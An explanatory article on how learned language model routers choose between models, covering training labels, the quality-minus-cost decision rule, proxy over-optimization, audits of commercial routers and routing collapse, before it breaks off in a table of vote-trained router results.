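# What learned language model routers are trained to optimize

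## How a router works and where its training labels come from

A language model router is a small learned system that reads a prompt and picks which language model will answer it, usually before any model has produced an answer. The models it can choose from are called its pool. Companies use routers because language models differ greatly in price and in what they do well, and sending every prompt to the most expensive model wastes money on prompts that a cheaper one could handle, such as a question about the capital of France. A request for a mathematical proof may still need the expensive model.

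A cascade also selects between models, but it tries a cheap model first and uses a more expensive one only if the first answer looks too weak. "Router" can also mean a small gate inside a single model. Many models contain blocks called experts, and the gate sends each piece of text to a few of them. Engineers train this gate together with the rest of the network. In their survey of the field, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) instead treat a router as a separate layer on top of models that other people trained independently. A company can therefore change what its router is trained on without changing the models underneath.

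### From prompts to a choice

A team that builds a router first collects prompts, either from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or from the traffic of a live service. It then needs an outcome for each combination of prompt and model, and the thorough way to get these is to run every model on every prompt. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for 18 models. The software scores each answer with a measure suited to the task and calculates the price from the number of tokens, the word fragments that providers bill by. The result is a table with a row for each prompt, a column for each model, and a score and a cost in every cell.

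Many companies have no such table, only logs with one answer per prompt, from whichever model was in service at the time. Moslem and Kelleher describe methods that learn from these logs, but the methods have to correct for how the old system assigned prompts. If it sent the hard ones to the large model, that model's success rate in the logs will understate its ability.

Even a full table of results can be misleading, because a language model may get a prompt right on one run and wrong on the next. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example in which a small model succeeds on a prompt 60% of the time and a mid-sized one 90% of the time. If each model is run once, there is a 6% chance that only the small model succeeds, which makes the label rank them backwards, and a 58% chance that both succeed or both fail, which makes the label rank them equally.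 Running each model many times and recording its success rate would mostly fix this, but would cost many times as much.

The team then trains a predictor on these outcomes to estimate how each model in the pool would score on a new prompt. Some predictors look up the most similar prompts in the table and average their scores. Others are small neural networks, or language models fine-tuned for the job. Lai and Ye (2026) argue in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* that most of these predictors specialize to one stream of prompts and one pool, and typically need new data and new training when a provider replaces a model. Their own router, RouteFM, predicts each model's quality and cost from that model's results on earlier prompts (as few as eight), without being given the model's name. In training, Lai and Ye also penalize RouteFM for the quality lost when it favours a worse model over the best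 one available, because a predictor can be accurate on average and still misrank models on the prompts where the ranking matters.

The predictor's output is a list of numbers, and a decision rule turns the list into a choice. The common rule picks the model with the highest predicted quality minus a price penalty:

$$m^*(x) = \arg\max_{m}\,\bigl[\hat{q}_m(x) - \lambda\,\hat{c}_m(x)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{q}_m(x)$ is the predicted quality of model $m$ on that prompt, $\hat{c}_m(x)$ is its predicted cost, and $\lambda$ (lambda) is a non-negative number the operator sets to weigh cost against quality. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a lambda of 0.01 means that each extra unit of cost must raise predicted quality by at least one percentage point. When lambda is zero, cost does not affect the decision.

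The same rule appears in other notations. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) gives quality a weight of $\alpha$ and low cost a weight of $1-\alpha$, which leads to identical choices when $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With only two models, the rule becomes a threshold, and the router picks the more expensive model when its predicted advantage is larger than $\lambda$ times the difference in cost.

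*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proved that for any average budget there is a lambda at which the rule achieves the highest predicted quality possible when assigning one model to each prompt. Where two models tie, the router may have to split those prompts between them at random to spend exactly the budget. Dekoninck and colleagues stress that the strategy fails when the quality estimates are inaccurate. They found cost easier to estimate than quality, since the length of the prompt, the typical length of a model's answers and the price per token already give a usable figure.

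The proof also holds for any definition of "quality". Dekoninck and colleagues let it stand for accuracy, user preference or any other indicator of performance, and Feng and colleagues let it stand for accuracy, word overlap with a reference answer, or a grade from a language model. The rule is therefore an efficient way to increase whatever the labels measured, and it would be just as optimal if they measured the length of the answer.

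### The four kinds of label

An answer-key label records whether an answer is correct, checked against a known solution or a test, such as a set of test cases for a program. A human vote is a person's choice between two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. A judge score is a grade or comparison that a language model produces. Many teams instead get their scores from a reward model, which is trained, usually on human preferences, to give answers numerical scores. A behavioural signal is something users do that the operator treats as feedback, such as rating an answer or coming back the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists users' switching between models among the signals used to train ChatGPT's router.

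Teams often mix label sources. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024), for example, started with human votes and added labels from answer keys and a language model judge.

Votes need an extra step before a router can use them, because a vote compares two models without scoring either. The best-known collection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website renamed Arena in January 2026. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

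To turn the votes into scores, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength score and derives from the difference of two scores the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The strengths of models $i$ and $j$ are $s_i$ and $s_j$. If they are equal, each model wins half the time. A lead of 0.2 gives the stronger model about 55% of the votes, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The statistician estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Only differences in strength matter, so the statistician can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. The method also yields a prediction for two models that no visitor compared directly, provided that other comparisons connect them.

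With only one overall score per model, and leaving cost aside, a router would send every prompt to the model with the highest score. It needs scores that vary with the prompt, which the method in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates. These scores measure how well a model wins votes, so if voters like confident answers, sounding confident raises a model's score.

### Proxies and over-optimization

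All four kinds of label are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what someone really wants. An answer key for arithmetic probably comes closest, though even that doesn't record whether the explanation helped anyone. An imperfect proxy can still be a good guide, but if a system optimizes too hard for it, what is really wanted stops improving or gets worse. This is called over-optimization.

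Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 100,000 pairs of answers labeled by the large model. Then they optimized a language model's answers for a high proxy score. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

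In the simplest version of the experiment, the language model wrote $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picked the best of them. The true score then followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from what the language model would have produced unselected (technically, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the weight on quality in the decision rule. The curve is an upside-down parabola. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the selected answers are no better than unselected ones.

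More labels help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment and found that the gain attainable from a proxy grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it, as long as the amount of optimization increases to match and doesn't overshoot. At that rate, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

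Neither team tested a router. They studied systems that write answers or select from a great many drafts. A router chooses among at most a few dozen already trained models, so it may have much less room to over-optimize a proxy, and the curve may not apply to it.

### One pool, two targets

The choice of label matters even if a router doesn't over-optimize anything. Suppose a router chooses between two models for a particular type of prompt, and its predictor has learned the following invented figures exactly. The small model is correct 70% of the time and costs 1 unit per answer, while the large model is correct 85% of the time and costs 10 units. When people see both answers, they prefer the small model's 55% of the time and the large model's 45%, perhaps because the small model writes in a friendlier way.

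| Training target | Lambda | Small model's value | Large model's value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | Large |
| Correctness | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.75 | Large |
| Correctness | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.65 | Small |
| Votes | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Small |
| Votes | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.35 | Small |
| Votes | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.25 | Small |

When the target is correctness, the operator has to trade accuracy against cost. The large model is 15 percentage points more accurate and costs 9 units more, so it wins as long as lambda is below 0.15/9, or about 0.017. When the target is votes, the small model is both cheaper and more popular, so it wins at any lambda of zero or more, even if the operator has an unlimited budget.

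At a lambda of 0.01, swapping one set of labels for the other moves every prompt of this type from the large model to the small one. This cuts the cost by 90% and gives users the answer that most of them prefer, but the share of correct answers falls from 85% to 70%. Feng and colleagues describe the different training signals as surrogates for a single objective, differing only in how performance can be observed. That seems right once someone has defined performance, but nobody has in this example, and two reasonable signals lead to opposite routing decisions.

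People who work on routing disagree about which training target is right. *Meta-Router* (2025) argues that in fields that require professional knowledge, such as healthcare and programming, gold-standard evaluations measure quality more reliably than preference data do. Chiang and colleagues had argued earlier that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish, so a router for such tasks has to learn from something other than right answers.

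The router's training target arguably needs scrutiny of its own, even when every model in the pool has passed its tests. Both models in the example could have passed the same tests, and the choice of labels alone would still determine whether users get a correct answer 85% or 70% of the time.

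## The case for buying correct answers at the lowest cost, and what that target rewards

An operator who trains a router on cost and correctness wants as many correct answers as a given budget can buy. The best argument for this target is that outsiders can check it. They can see whether a program passes its tests, and the provider's bill shows the price of an answer. The only judgement left is how much a correct answer is worth. The operator has to make it openly by choosing lambda, the price penalty in the decision rule, so a customer who thinks the operator spends too little can dispute a specific number.

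Style also counts for little under this target, because a model scores no better on an answer key by sounding confident or agreeing with the user. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that accurate predictions and the standard rule together yield the most correct answers possible for the money. Most people would probably choose this target over any other for code that has to run or accounts that have to add up.

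Recording correctness takes care. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, and about 65% of the answers hit the length limit they had set. Their software also failed to find an answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers, against 5.4% of the largest model's. A team that marks all of these as wrong will underrate the small model, and its router will learn to overspend. An engineer who reads the answers can, however, spot and fix these errors.

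Routers trained on this target fail in several other ways, and the target is not always the cause. One way to tell is to imagine a router that has perfect predictions of each model's chance of answering a prompt correctly and of what the answer will cost. Any failure that remains comes from the target or the pool of models, while better prediction would fix the rest.

### How researchers score these routers

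RouterBench, a public benchmark from 2024, stores model answers with their grades and prices, so a researcher can test a router without paying for model calls. It holds about 405,000 results from 11 models on 8 datasets, according to the benchmark comparison in *RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026). RouterArena, a later benchmark, has only about 8,400 prompts but covers 42 models and 23 datasets.

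Both benchmarks score routers by Pareto efficiency. A router is Pareto efficient if no alternative gets more answers right for the same money or less. Researchers run the router at several values of lambda and plot its average accuracy against its average cost.

The natural baseline for this plot is a random router, which ignores the prompt and splits traffic between two models by chance. The invented models from the previous section were correct 70% and 85% of the time, at costs of 1 and 10 units. Sending a random third of the prompts to the large model gives 75% accuracy at an average cost of 4 units. A router with the same average cost and lower accuracy is therefore worse than random routing.

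*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the learned routers in the original RouterBench experiments did better than a random mix of efficient models. On Feng and colleagues' own benchmark of 4,767 prompts, however, learned routers improved on the strongest single model by 14.6% in relative terms. Always picking the largest model cost the most and performed only moderately well, because smaller models correctly answered many of the prompts it got wrong. The two results are compatible, since a random mix can never be more accurate than its best member, but a router can be if the models in its pool fail on different prompts.

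Feng and colleagues also found that no router was best across all tasks and budgets. When they tightened the cost constraint, the ranking of routers reversed in favour of lightweight designs. They don't attribute this to a single cause, but a likely one is that a high cost weight (lambda) makes the decision depend mostly on cost, which even a simple router can predict well. A sophisticated quality predictor is worth using only when the decision depends mostly on quality. Anyone choosing a router from a ranking therefore needs to know which cost weight produced it.

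### An audit of six commercial routers

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at the company Fastino Labs sent 800 prompts to six commercial routers, testing several at more than one setting, for 14 settings in all. The prompts came from public benchmarks in eight equally sized categories, including coding, office work and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. They recorded which model the router picked for each prompt, then ran that model and graded its answer themselves, so that every price and grade came from the same procedure.

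Their baseline was a router that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap Google model, and Claude Opus 5, an expensive Anthropic model run at a high reasoning level. They adjusted the odds until the baseline cost as much as the router under test. None of the 14 router settings beat the baseline. The table gives the best setting of each router.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 prompts | Correct | Difference from random router, in percentage points |
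|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
| Nadir (two tiers) | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| OpenRouter (auto-beta, xhigh) | $56.62 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Azure (quality) | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond (quality) | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| Orca (adaptive) | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |

Thirteen settings did worse than the random router by more than the margin of error. The exception was vLLM Semantic Router, which Wang and colleagues set up with their own training prompts.

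These results probably reflect the pools more than the routers' judgement. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so a random mix of the two gets at least 81% right at almost any budget. A router loses to that mix just by spending money on other models, and Orca picked 96 different ones. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two weeks before the test, and some routers didn't offer it yet. For those, Wang and colleagues ran a second comparison against a random mix of two slightly older OpenAI models. With the baselines matched, five of the 14 settings came within the margin of error and nine still lost.

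The audit is also weaker evidence against the cost-and-correctness target than it looks, because some of these products don't optimize for it. OpenRouter's router picks the models its users have called most often for similar tasks in the past week. vLLM Semantic Router selects models on accuracy alone. Nadir offered only four Claude models, so a customer couldn't have built the winning pair there. Wang and colleagues think that when a commercial router does worse than chance, its pool is the more likely cause. They calculated that even a router given the exact difficulty of each prompt would gain at most one percentage point from having more than two models.

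### Why the hardest prompts go to the cheap model

In the audit, Wang and colleagues also measured how often harder prompts went to more capable models. They compared pairs of prompts that differed in difficulty and had gone to models of different ability. Their measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, is 1 if the harder prompt always went to the more capable model, 0 if it did half the time and −1 if it never did. No commercial setting scored above 0.20.

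They trace this to the target, and the argument needs only a little mathematics. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives each test-taker a capability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $d$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, with a question in place of the opponent. If the strong model has capability $\theta_1$ and the weak one $\theta_2$, then escalating a prompt (sending it to the strong model instead of the weak one) raises the chance of a correct answer by

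$$g(d) = \sigma(\theta_1 - d) - \sigma(\theta_2 - d)$$

The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, which requires the curve to be equally steep at $\theta_1 - d$ and $\theta_2 - d$. The curve is steepest at zero and flattens symmetrically on both sides, so two different points have the same slope only if one is the negative of the other. That gives $d = (\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, halfway between the two capabilities. The gain approaches zero on much harder prompts, where both terms approach 0, and on much easier ones, where both approach 1.

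With invented capabilities of 2 and 0, the figures are:

| Difficulty | Strong model correct | Weak model correct | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 22 points |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 4 points |

Suppose lambda times the extra cost is 0.10, so escalation must raise the chance of a correct answer by at least ten percentage points. The rule then escalates prompts with a difficulty between about −2 and 4. It sends both trivial prompts and a prompt of difficulty 5 to the weak model.

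Wang and colleagues checked this on their test prompts by moving one fifth of them at a time from a cheap model to an expensive one. Moving the second-hardest fifth raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points more than moving the hardest fifth, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. The same held on three of the four other sets of results they tried. The exception was RouterBench.

A router with perfect predictions would behave this way too, so the pattern comes from the target, but poor prediction probably adds to it. A perfect router would still separate easy prompts from moderately hard ones, and most of the commercial routers barely did so. Difficulty is hard to predict from a prompt. Wang and colleagues' best predictor ordered prompts from the same benchmark by difficulty with a gamma of 0.39 when it had trained on that category of task, and 0.28 when it hadn't. Ten times as much training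 data did not improve the second figure.

### Whether hopeless prompts deserve the better model

Wang and colleagues consider the treatment of the hardest prompts a defect. They argue that users would want the more capable model to attempt such a prompt, and would ask it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. Partial credit might show a difference that right-or-wrong grading misses, but they consider it difficult to assign, so they call their position a design choice that readers who disagree can ignore.

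A defender of the standard target could reasonably object that when no model can solve a prompt, using the expensive model only raises the price of a wrong answer, and that the money would have bought correct answers on other prompts. With any positive lambda, the rule picks the cheaper model in this case, as the defender thinks it should. Wang and colleagues describe the standard target as indifferent between models here, but that is true only of its accuracy term.

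The stronger model's failures may also be harder to notice. Garg and Sagtani found that the two larger Gemma models sometimes wrote confident, well-organized answers to medical exam questions but chose the wrong option. A language model grading these answers gave them full marks, and a patient could make the same mistake.

Probably the best reply to the defender is that nobody knows in advance that a prompt is hopeless. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per prompt, so a model with a 10% chance of success would usually be recorded as a failure. But the standard rule already counts a 10% chance as a gain, provided that the predictor has learned it. Partial credit can be handled in a similar way. If an unfinished proof is useful to a mathematician, the operator can give it half a mark in the training labels, and the rule will then count it. Both objections are reasons to improve the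 labels and keep the rule.

The replacement that Wang and colleagues propose also has a weakness. They class a prompt as hard if at least half of their 26 models fail it, which covers 26.2% of the test set. On these prompts, a router is scored on the share it sends to the strong model, regardless of accuracy or cost. It can therefore score well by spending money without improving any answers. In their data, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash on the hard prompts by 7.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 7.6, so they can't rule out that sending those prompts to the stronger model produced no extra correct answers. The defender of the lowest-cost target has the better argument when prompts really are hopeless. If they only look hopeless, the answer depends on the value of partial success, which the audit didn't measure.

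### Short answers and familiar sources

Answer length also matters because longer answers cost more. Suppose escalating one prompt raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 points and produces a 500-token answer, while escalating another raises it by 20 points and produces a 5,000-token answer. The second prompt gains more accuracy, but the first gains five times as much per token, so a router on a tight budget escalates the first.

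Wang and colleagues tested routing between a cheap, weak model and an expensive one. Sending the expensive model the fifth of prompts with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at $1.03 per 1,000 prompts. Sending it the hardest fifth instead was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate and cost nearly 70 times as much. Sending it prompts between the 60th and 80th percentile of answer length was more accurate than sending it the hardest fifth, at 46% of the cost. They use the term "accuracy hacking" for a router calling the better model when doing so is cheap, whether or not the prompt is difficult. Prompts with long answers tend to be harder, yet under five commercial router settings, these prompts tended to go to cheaper models. Earlier studies may have missed the pattern because most RouterBench prompts are multiple-choice questions, whose answers differ little in length.

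This effect comes from the target, and perfect predictions would strengthen it, but it isn't obviously a mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest charging every answer at its model's average cost, arguing that a router chooses the model and doesn't control the answer's length. However, the operator still pays for the actual tokens, and a router trained on average costs would waste some of that money. The assumption that all correct answers are worth the same is more questionable. A correct reply to a trivia question counts as much as a correct financial spreadsheet, and if the spreadsheet matters more to users, it should carry more weight in the training labels.

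The third pattern is routing prompts by their source. Most commercial routers sent nearly all the prompts from a given benchmark to one model, and their choices within a benchmark had little to do with difficulty. A router can score well this way when the test set mixes easy and hard benchmarks, because recognizing a grade-school maths problem is easier than judging how hard it is. When Wang and colleagues charged actual costs, sorting by source beat random routing at the two lowest budgets. When they charged average costs, it tied or lost, which means much of its apparent advantage had come from sources with short answers. A router that sorts by source will also send simple sums to an expensive model if the maths questions in its training data happen to be difficult.

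Inaccurate prediction is part of the problem here. A router with perfect predictions would choose a model based on the individual prompt rather than its source, but an imperfect router gains little from learning more than the source when its target averages over a few benchmarks. Sorting by source can also be the right policy. On SPROUT, an older collection of results from 13 models, it did better than sorting by difficulty, which suggests that some of those models were specialists.

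Wang and colleagues also built a router that avoids all these patterns by sending the prompts it predicts to be hardest to Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was no more accurate than random routing. When they replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash with gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model, even a router that knew the true difficulty of every prompt did worse than random routing, by 6.4 percentage points at $40 per 1,000 prompts. The hardest prompts tended to have the longest answers, so that router spent its budget where each dollar added the least accuracy. These results strongly support their claim that the standard target rewards the patterns. They also mean that an operator who wants difficult prompts to go to the strong model has to accept fewer correct answers for the same money.

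### Routers that overpay

Some routers send nearly every prompt to the same model, which researchers call routing collapse. Guannan Lai and Han-Jia Ye described it in February 2026. On RouterBench, several routers sent almost every prompt to GPT-4, the most expensive model in the pool, once the budget allowed it. A router that knew the recorded results and chose the cheapest model tied for best on each prompt would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of them.

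Moslem and Kelleher summarize the original explanation as a mismatch between the scores a router learns to predict and the comparison it has to make. When two models are nearly tied, a small error in a score can change which one the router picks. As the budget grows and more models become affordable, these errors increasingly lead the router to pick the strongest one.

The revised version of the paper, *When LLM Routers Overpay* by Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), corrects this account. If the errors were symmetric, they would favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. Something has to push them in one direction. Lai and colleagues split the router's score for model $i$ on prompt $x$ into two parts:

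$$S_i(x) = \bar{S}_i + r_i(x)$$

The first part is the model's average score over all prompts, and the second is the adjustment for this prompt. If two models have the same average and the adjustments are symmetric, each wins half of the near-ties. If the expensive model has the higher average, it wins more than half.

They tested this by adding artificial noise to scores on four benchmarks. With symmetric noise alone, the expensive model won about 50% of the comparisons. A small bonus for models that had done better in training raised its share to 68–79%, and assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought it back to about 50%. Trained routers behaved the same way. A regression router favoured the expensive model in 97.6% of such comparisons. It did so in 98.6% when it used only the average scores, and in roughly half when it used only the prompt-specific adjustments.

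The router is right to give a strong model a higher average score. This becomes expensive because Lai and colleagues set a maximum price per prompt and let the router choose the highest-scoring model below it. Price plays no further part under the cap, which amounts to setting lambda to zero. On RouterBench, 94.7% of the prompts had equally good models at different prices, so the router could overpay on almost every prompt. A router with perfect predictions and even a tiny positive lambda would choose the cheaper model each time.

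Adding a price penalty to an imperfect router may lower the best accuracy it can reach. When Lai and colleagues trained a regression router on quality minus cost, its highest accuracy on RouterBench was 78.5%, about two percentage points below that of most ordinary routers, presumably because it also avoided expensive models on prompts that needed them. They prefer their own router, EquiRouter, which learns to rank models by quality and uses price only to break ties. It matched the accuracy of the strongest model on RouterBench at 89% of that model's cost, while the best competing router did so at 98%.

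The ties mattered less than the paper's diagnosis suggests. Removing the tie-breaking rule raised EquiRouter's relative cost by only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Without training on rankings, the router never matched the strongest model on three of the four benchmarks. This measure doesn't cover the loosest budgets, where overpaying is worst, but most of the improvement still seems to have come from better predictions of which model would do best on a given prompt.

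### Routers that always pick the cheapest model

Garg and Sagtani observed the opposite collapse, toward the smallest model. They labeled each prompt with the smallest Gemma model whose answer earned full marks from a language model judge, and trained three routers to predict the label. In the training data, 79.3% of prompts were labeled with the smallest model available. All three routers learned to choose that model almost every time and matched the label on 79.3% to 79.4% of the test prompts, which is what always choosing it would have achieved.

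To find the cause of the collapse, Garg and Sagtani replaced the information about the prompts with random numbers in one run and shuffled the labels in another, and got the same results. They conclude that the imbalance in the labels was the entire cause, but the experiment equally suggests that their routers could extract almost nothing useful from the prompts. A router that had learned from the prompts would have departed from the 79.3% majority label whenever a prompt clearly needed a larger model.

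They also trained a router that gave the rarer labels more weight, and took its results as proof that the task is learnable. It recognized 47% of the prompts that belonged to the smallest model, 55% of those that belonged to the largest, and 13% and 9% of those that belonged to the two models in between. The average is about 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four models. This is weak evidence that the task is learnable, and it again suggests that poor prediction is a large part of the problem.

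The training method made things worse by counting every wrong label as an equal mistake. Choosing a larger model than necessary wastes a little money, while choosing one that can't answer the prompt loses the answer. A router trained on the actual cost-and-correctness target would weigh these two errors differently. In the test, the router chose a model that was too small 621 times and one that was larger than necessary once. In one case, a medical exam question asked which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy should receive. The smallest model answered "Rickets", the disease that the supplement prevents, and the two largest models answered correctly. On that exam, the smallest model answers 43% of the questions correctly and the largest 83%, so a router that collapses to the smallest model loses about 40 percentage points of accuracy.

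### When one model for everything is the right choice

Even a perfect router would send every prompt to one model if that model were always both the most accurate and the cheapest, so doing this isn't always a failure. Li and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, argue that something close to this happened in part of RouterWorld, their benchmark for conversational systems, which measures cost as waiting time.

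On single questions, they compared routers trained on the results of all seven models with routers trained on one randomly chosen model's result per question, as a company's logs might provide. The routers with less information were 24.7 percentage points more accurate on average but much slower. One of these, Avenger, always chose the largest model, getting 89.1% of the questions right but picking the fastest correct model on only 9.1%.

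Li and colleagues attribute this to missing comparisons, since a router that is never shown how a faster model would have done learns to make the safe choice. Their description of the set-up contains a simpler explanation for Avenger. They had it rank models by accuracy and speed together when it had full information, but by accuracy alone when it had partial information. Always using the most accurate model was an excellent solution to the accuracy-only target, and no real router in the comparison got more questions right.

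Li and colleagues make their claim about rational collapse for longer tasks, in which a model acts step by step, such as shopping on a website or tidying a simulated house. A capable model may be slow at each step and still finish early because it needs fewer steps. In the household tasks, Qwen3-235B, the largest model, typically took 18 steps, and GPT-OSS-20B took 50. Several routers trained on partial information ended up choosing a single model, usually Qwen3-235B. Li and colleagues call this collapse "rational given the reward structure" because the best planner makes the fewest errors and also saves time.

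Their results support this only in part. Over all the long tasks, Qwen3-235B was still the slowest of the six models, with a median of 16.4 seconds per task against 12.7 for GPT-OSS-20B. In a pool of three models, always choosing Qwen3-235B completed 68.0% of the tasks and picked the fastest successful model on 38.9%. A router trained on the same partial information reached 78.5% and 57.4%, so collapse was clearly a mistake in that pool, and better prediction avoided it. In the pool of six, always choosing Qwen3-235B completed 60.4% of the tasks, more than any trained router, but it picked the fastest successful model on only 13.3%, while one simple router did so on 31.2%. Collapse was therefore the best available policy there for an operator who cared only about success, but a poor one if waiting time also mattered.

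## The case for training on human votes

A router can learn from an answer key only if the prompt has a right answer. Many prompts don't, such as requests for a bedtime story, a tactful reply to a landlord or advice on whether to change jobs. Supporters of human votes would rather train the router on the votes of people who read the answers than train it on exam questions and hope that what it learns applies to these requests.

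They also argue that a router should serve the user. In a funding announcement from LMArena (2026), the company behind Chatbot Arena, the investor Peter Deng said that measures of progress in AI need to account for "how real people want to use these systems and what they prefer". Deng's firm had just led a $150 million investment in the company, which sells evaluations to AI labs, so he has an obvious financial interest in the idea. But the idea is still hard to dismiss, because if a parent reads two bedtime stories and prefers the first, no exam score can show that the router should have picked the second.

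Votes are also plentiful. LMArena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and more than 60 million conversations a month. Only a small fraction of these conversations end in a vote, but the company still had over 5 million votes to train its current router. Visitors write their own prompts, so their votes cover things people actually ask, and no benchmark offers as many such judgements. They vote without knowing which model wrote each answer, so a model's reputation can't sway them.

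Votes can also reveal differences that exams would miss. A system from *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* used votes to predict that OpenAI's o1-mini would be substantially better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and substantially worse at suspenseful horror stories. An exam could have found the first difference but not the second, because horror stories have no answer key.

### How RouteLLM learned from votes

RouteLLM (2024) is still the simplest example of a router trained on votes, although the models it chose between are long out of date. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, set aside 5,000 for validation, and dropped very short prompts, which left 65,000 comparisons between 64 models. Since 64 models form 2,016 pairs, the average pair had only about 32 votes, far too few to learn on which kinds of prompt one model beats the other.

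They dealt with this by sorting the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, which was based on votes, before training a router. The seven models in the top two tiers, including several versions of GPT-4, became the "strong" class, and the 17 models in the third tier became the "weak" class. A vote for Claude 1 over Vicuna 33B could then help predict how GPT-4 would do against Mixtral 8x7B, a cheap open model. Claude 2.1 ended up in the weak class and the older Claude 1 in the strong class because the tiers were based on votes, not release dates.

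Next, Ong and colleagues discarded the answers, because the router would have none to read when choosing a model. They kept only the prompt and the result, which was a win for the strong side, a win for the weak side or a tie. The drawback is that the router can't learn whether strong models win on a certain kind of prompt because their answers are correct, clear or long, only that they tend to win.

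From these results, the predictor learns to estimate the chance that the strong model will win on a new prompt $q$. The decision rule compares this chance with a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$R^{\alpha}(q) = \begin{cases} \text{strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{weak model} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher threshold saves money because it sends fewer prompts to the strong model. If the predicted chance is 0.6, the prompt goes to the strong model at a threshold of 0.5 and to the weak one at 0.7. An operator who can afford to send 30% of prompts to the strong model sets the threshold so that 30% of prompts have a predicted chance above it.

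If the predictor treats a tie as a separate outcome, as one of the four RouteLLM designs did, ties make the router more likely to choose the weak model. Suppose the strong model wins 40% of the time, loses 20% and ties 40%. At a threshold of 0.5, the router sends the prompt to the weak model, even though the strong one wins twice as often as it loses. This seems sensible when the strong model is much more expensive, because a user who sees no difference between two answers loses nothing by getting the cheaper one. Ong and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost $24.70 per million tokens and Mixtral $0.24.

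### What votes alone achieved on MT Bench

Ong and colleagues built the predictor in four ways. Similarity-weighted ranking fits a new Bradley–Terry model for every incoming prompt and weights votes on very similar prompts about ten times as heavily as votes on unrelated ones. Matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems, represents each model and each prompt as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. The other two methods fine-tune existing language models. These are BERT, a small model from 2018, and Llama 3 8B, a much larger one that outputs the winner as if it were the next word in a text.

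They tested the routers on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. Their main measure was the share of the quality gap between the two models that a router recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{r_{\text{router}} - r_{\text{weak}}}{r_{\text{strong}} - r_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $r$ is an average score on the benchmark. A router that sends everything to GPT-4 recovers the whole gap but saves no money, so Ong and colleagues averaged the measure over ten budgets. A random router that sends 30% of prompts to GPT-4 recovers about 30% of the gap, and its average over all budgets is about 0.5. These are the results for routers trained only on votes:

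| Router | Average share of gap recovered | GPT-4 calls needed to recover 50% | GPT-4 calls needed to recover 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 49% | 78% |
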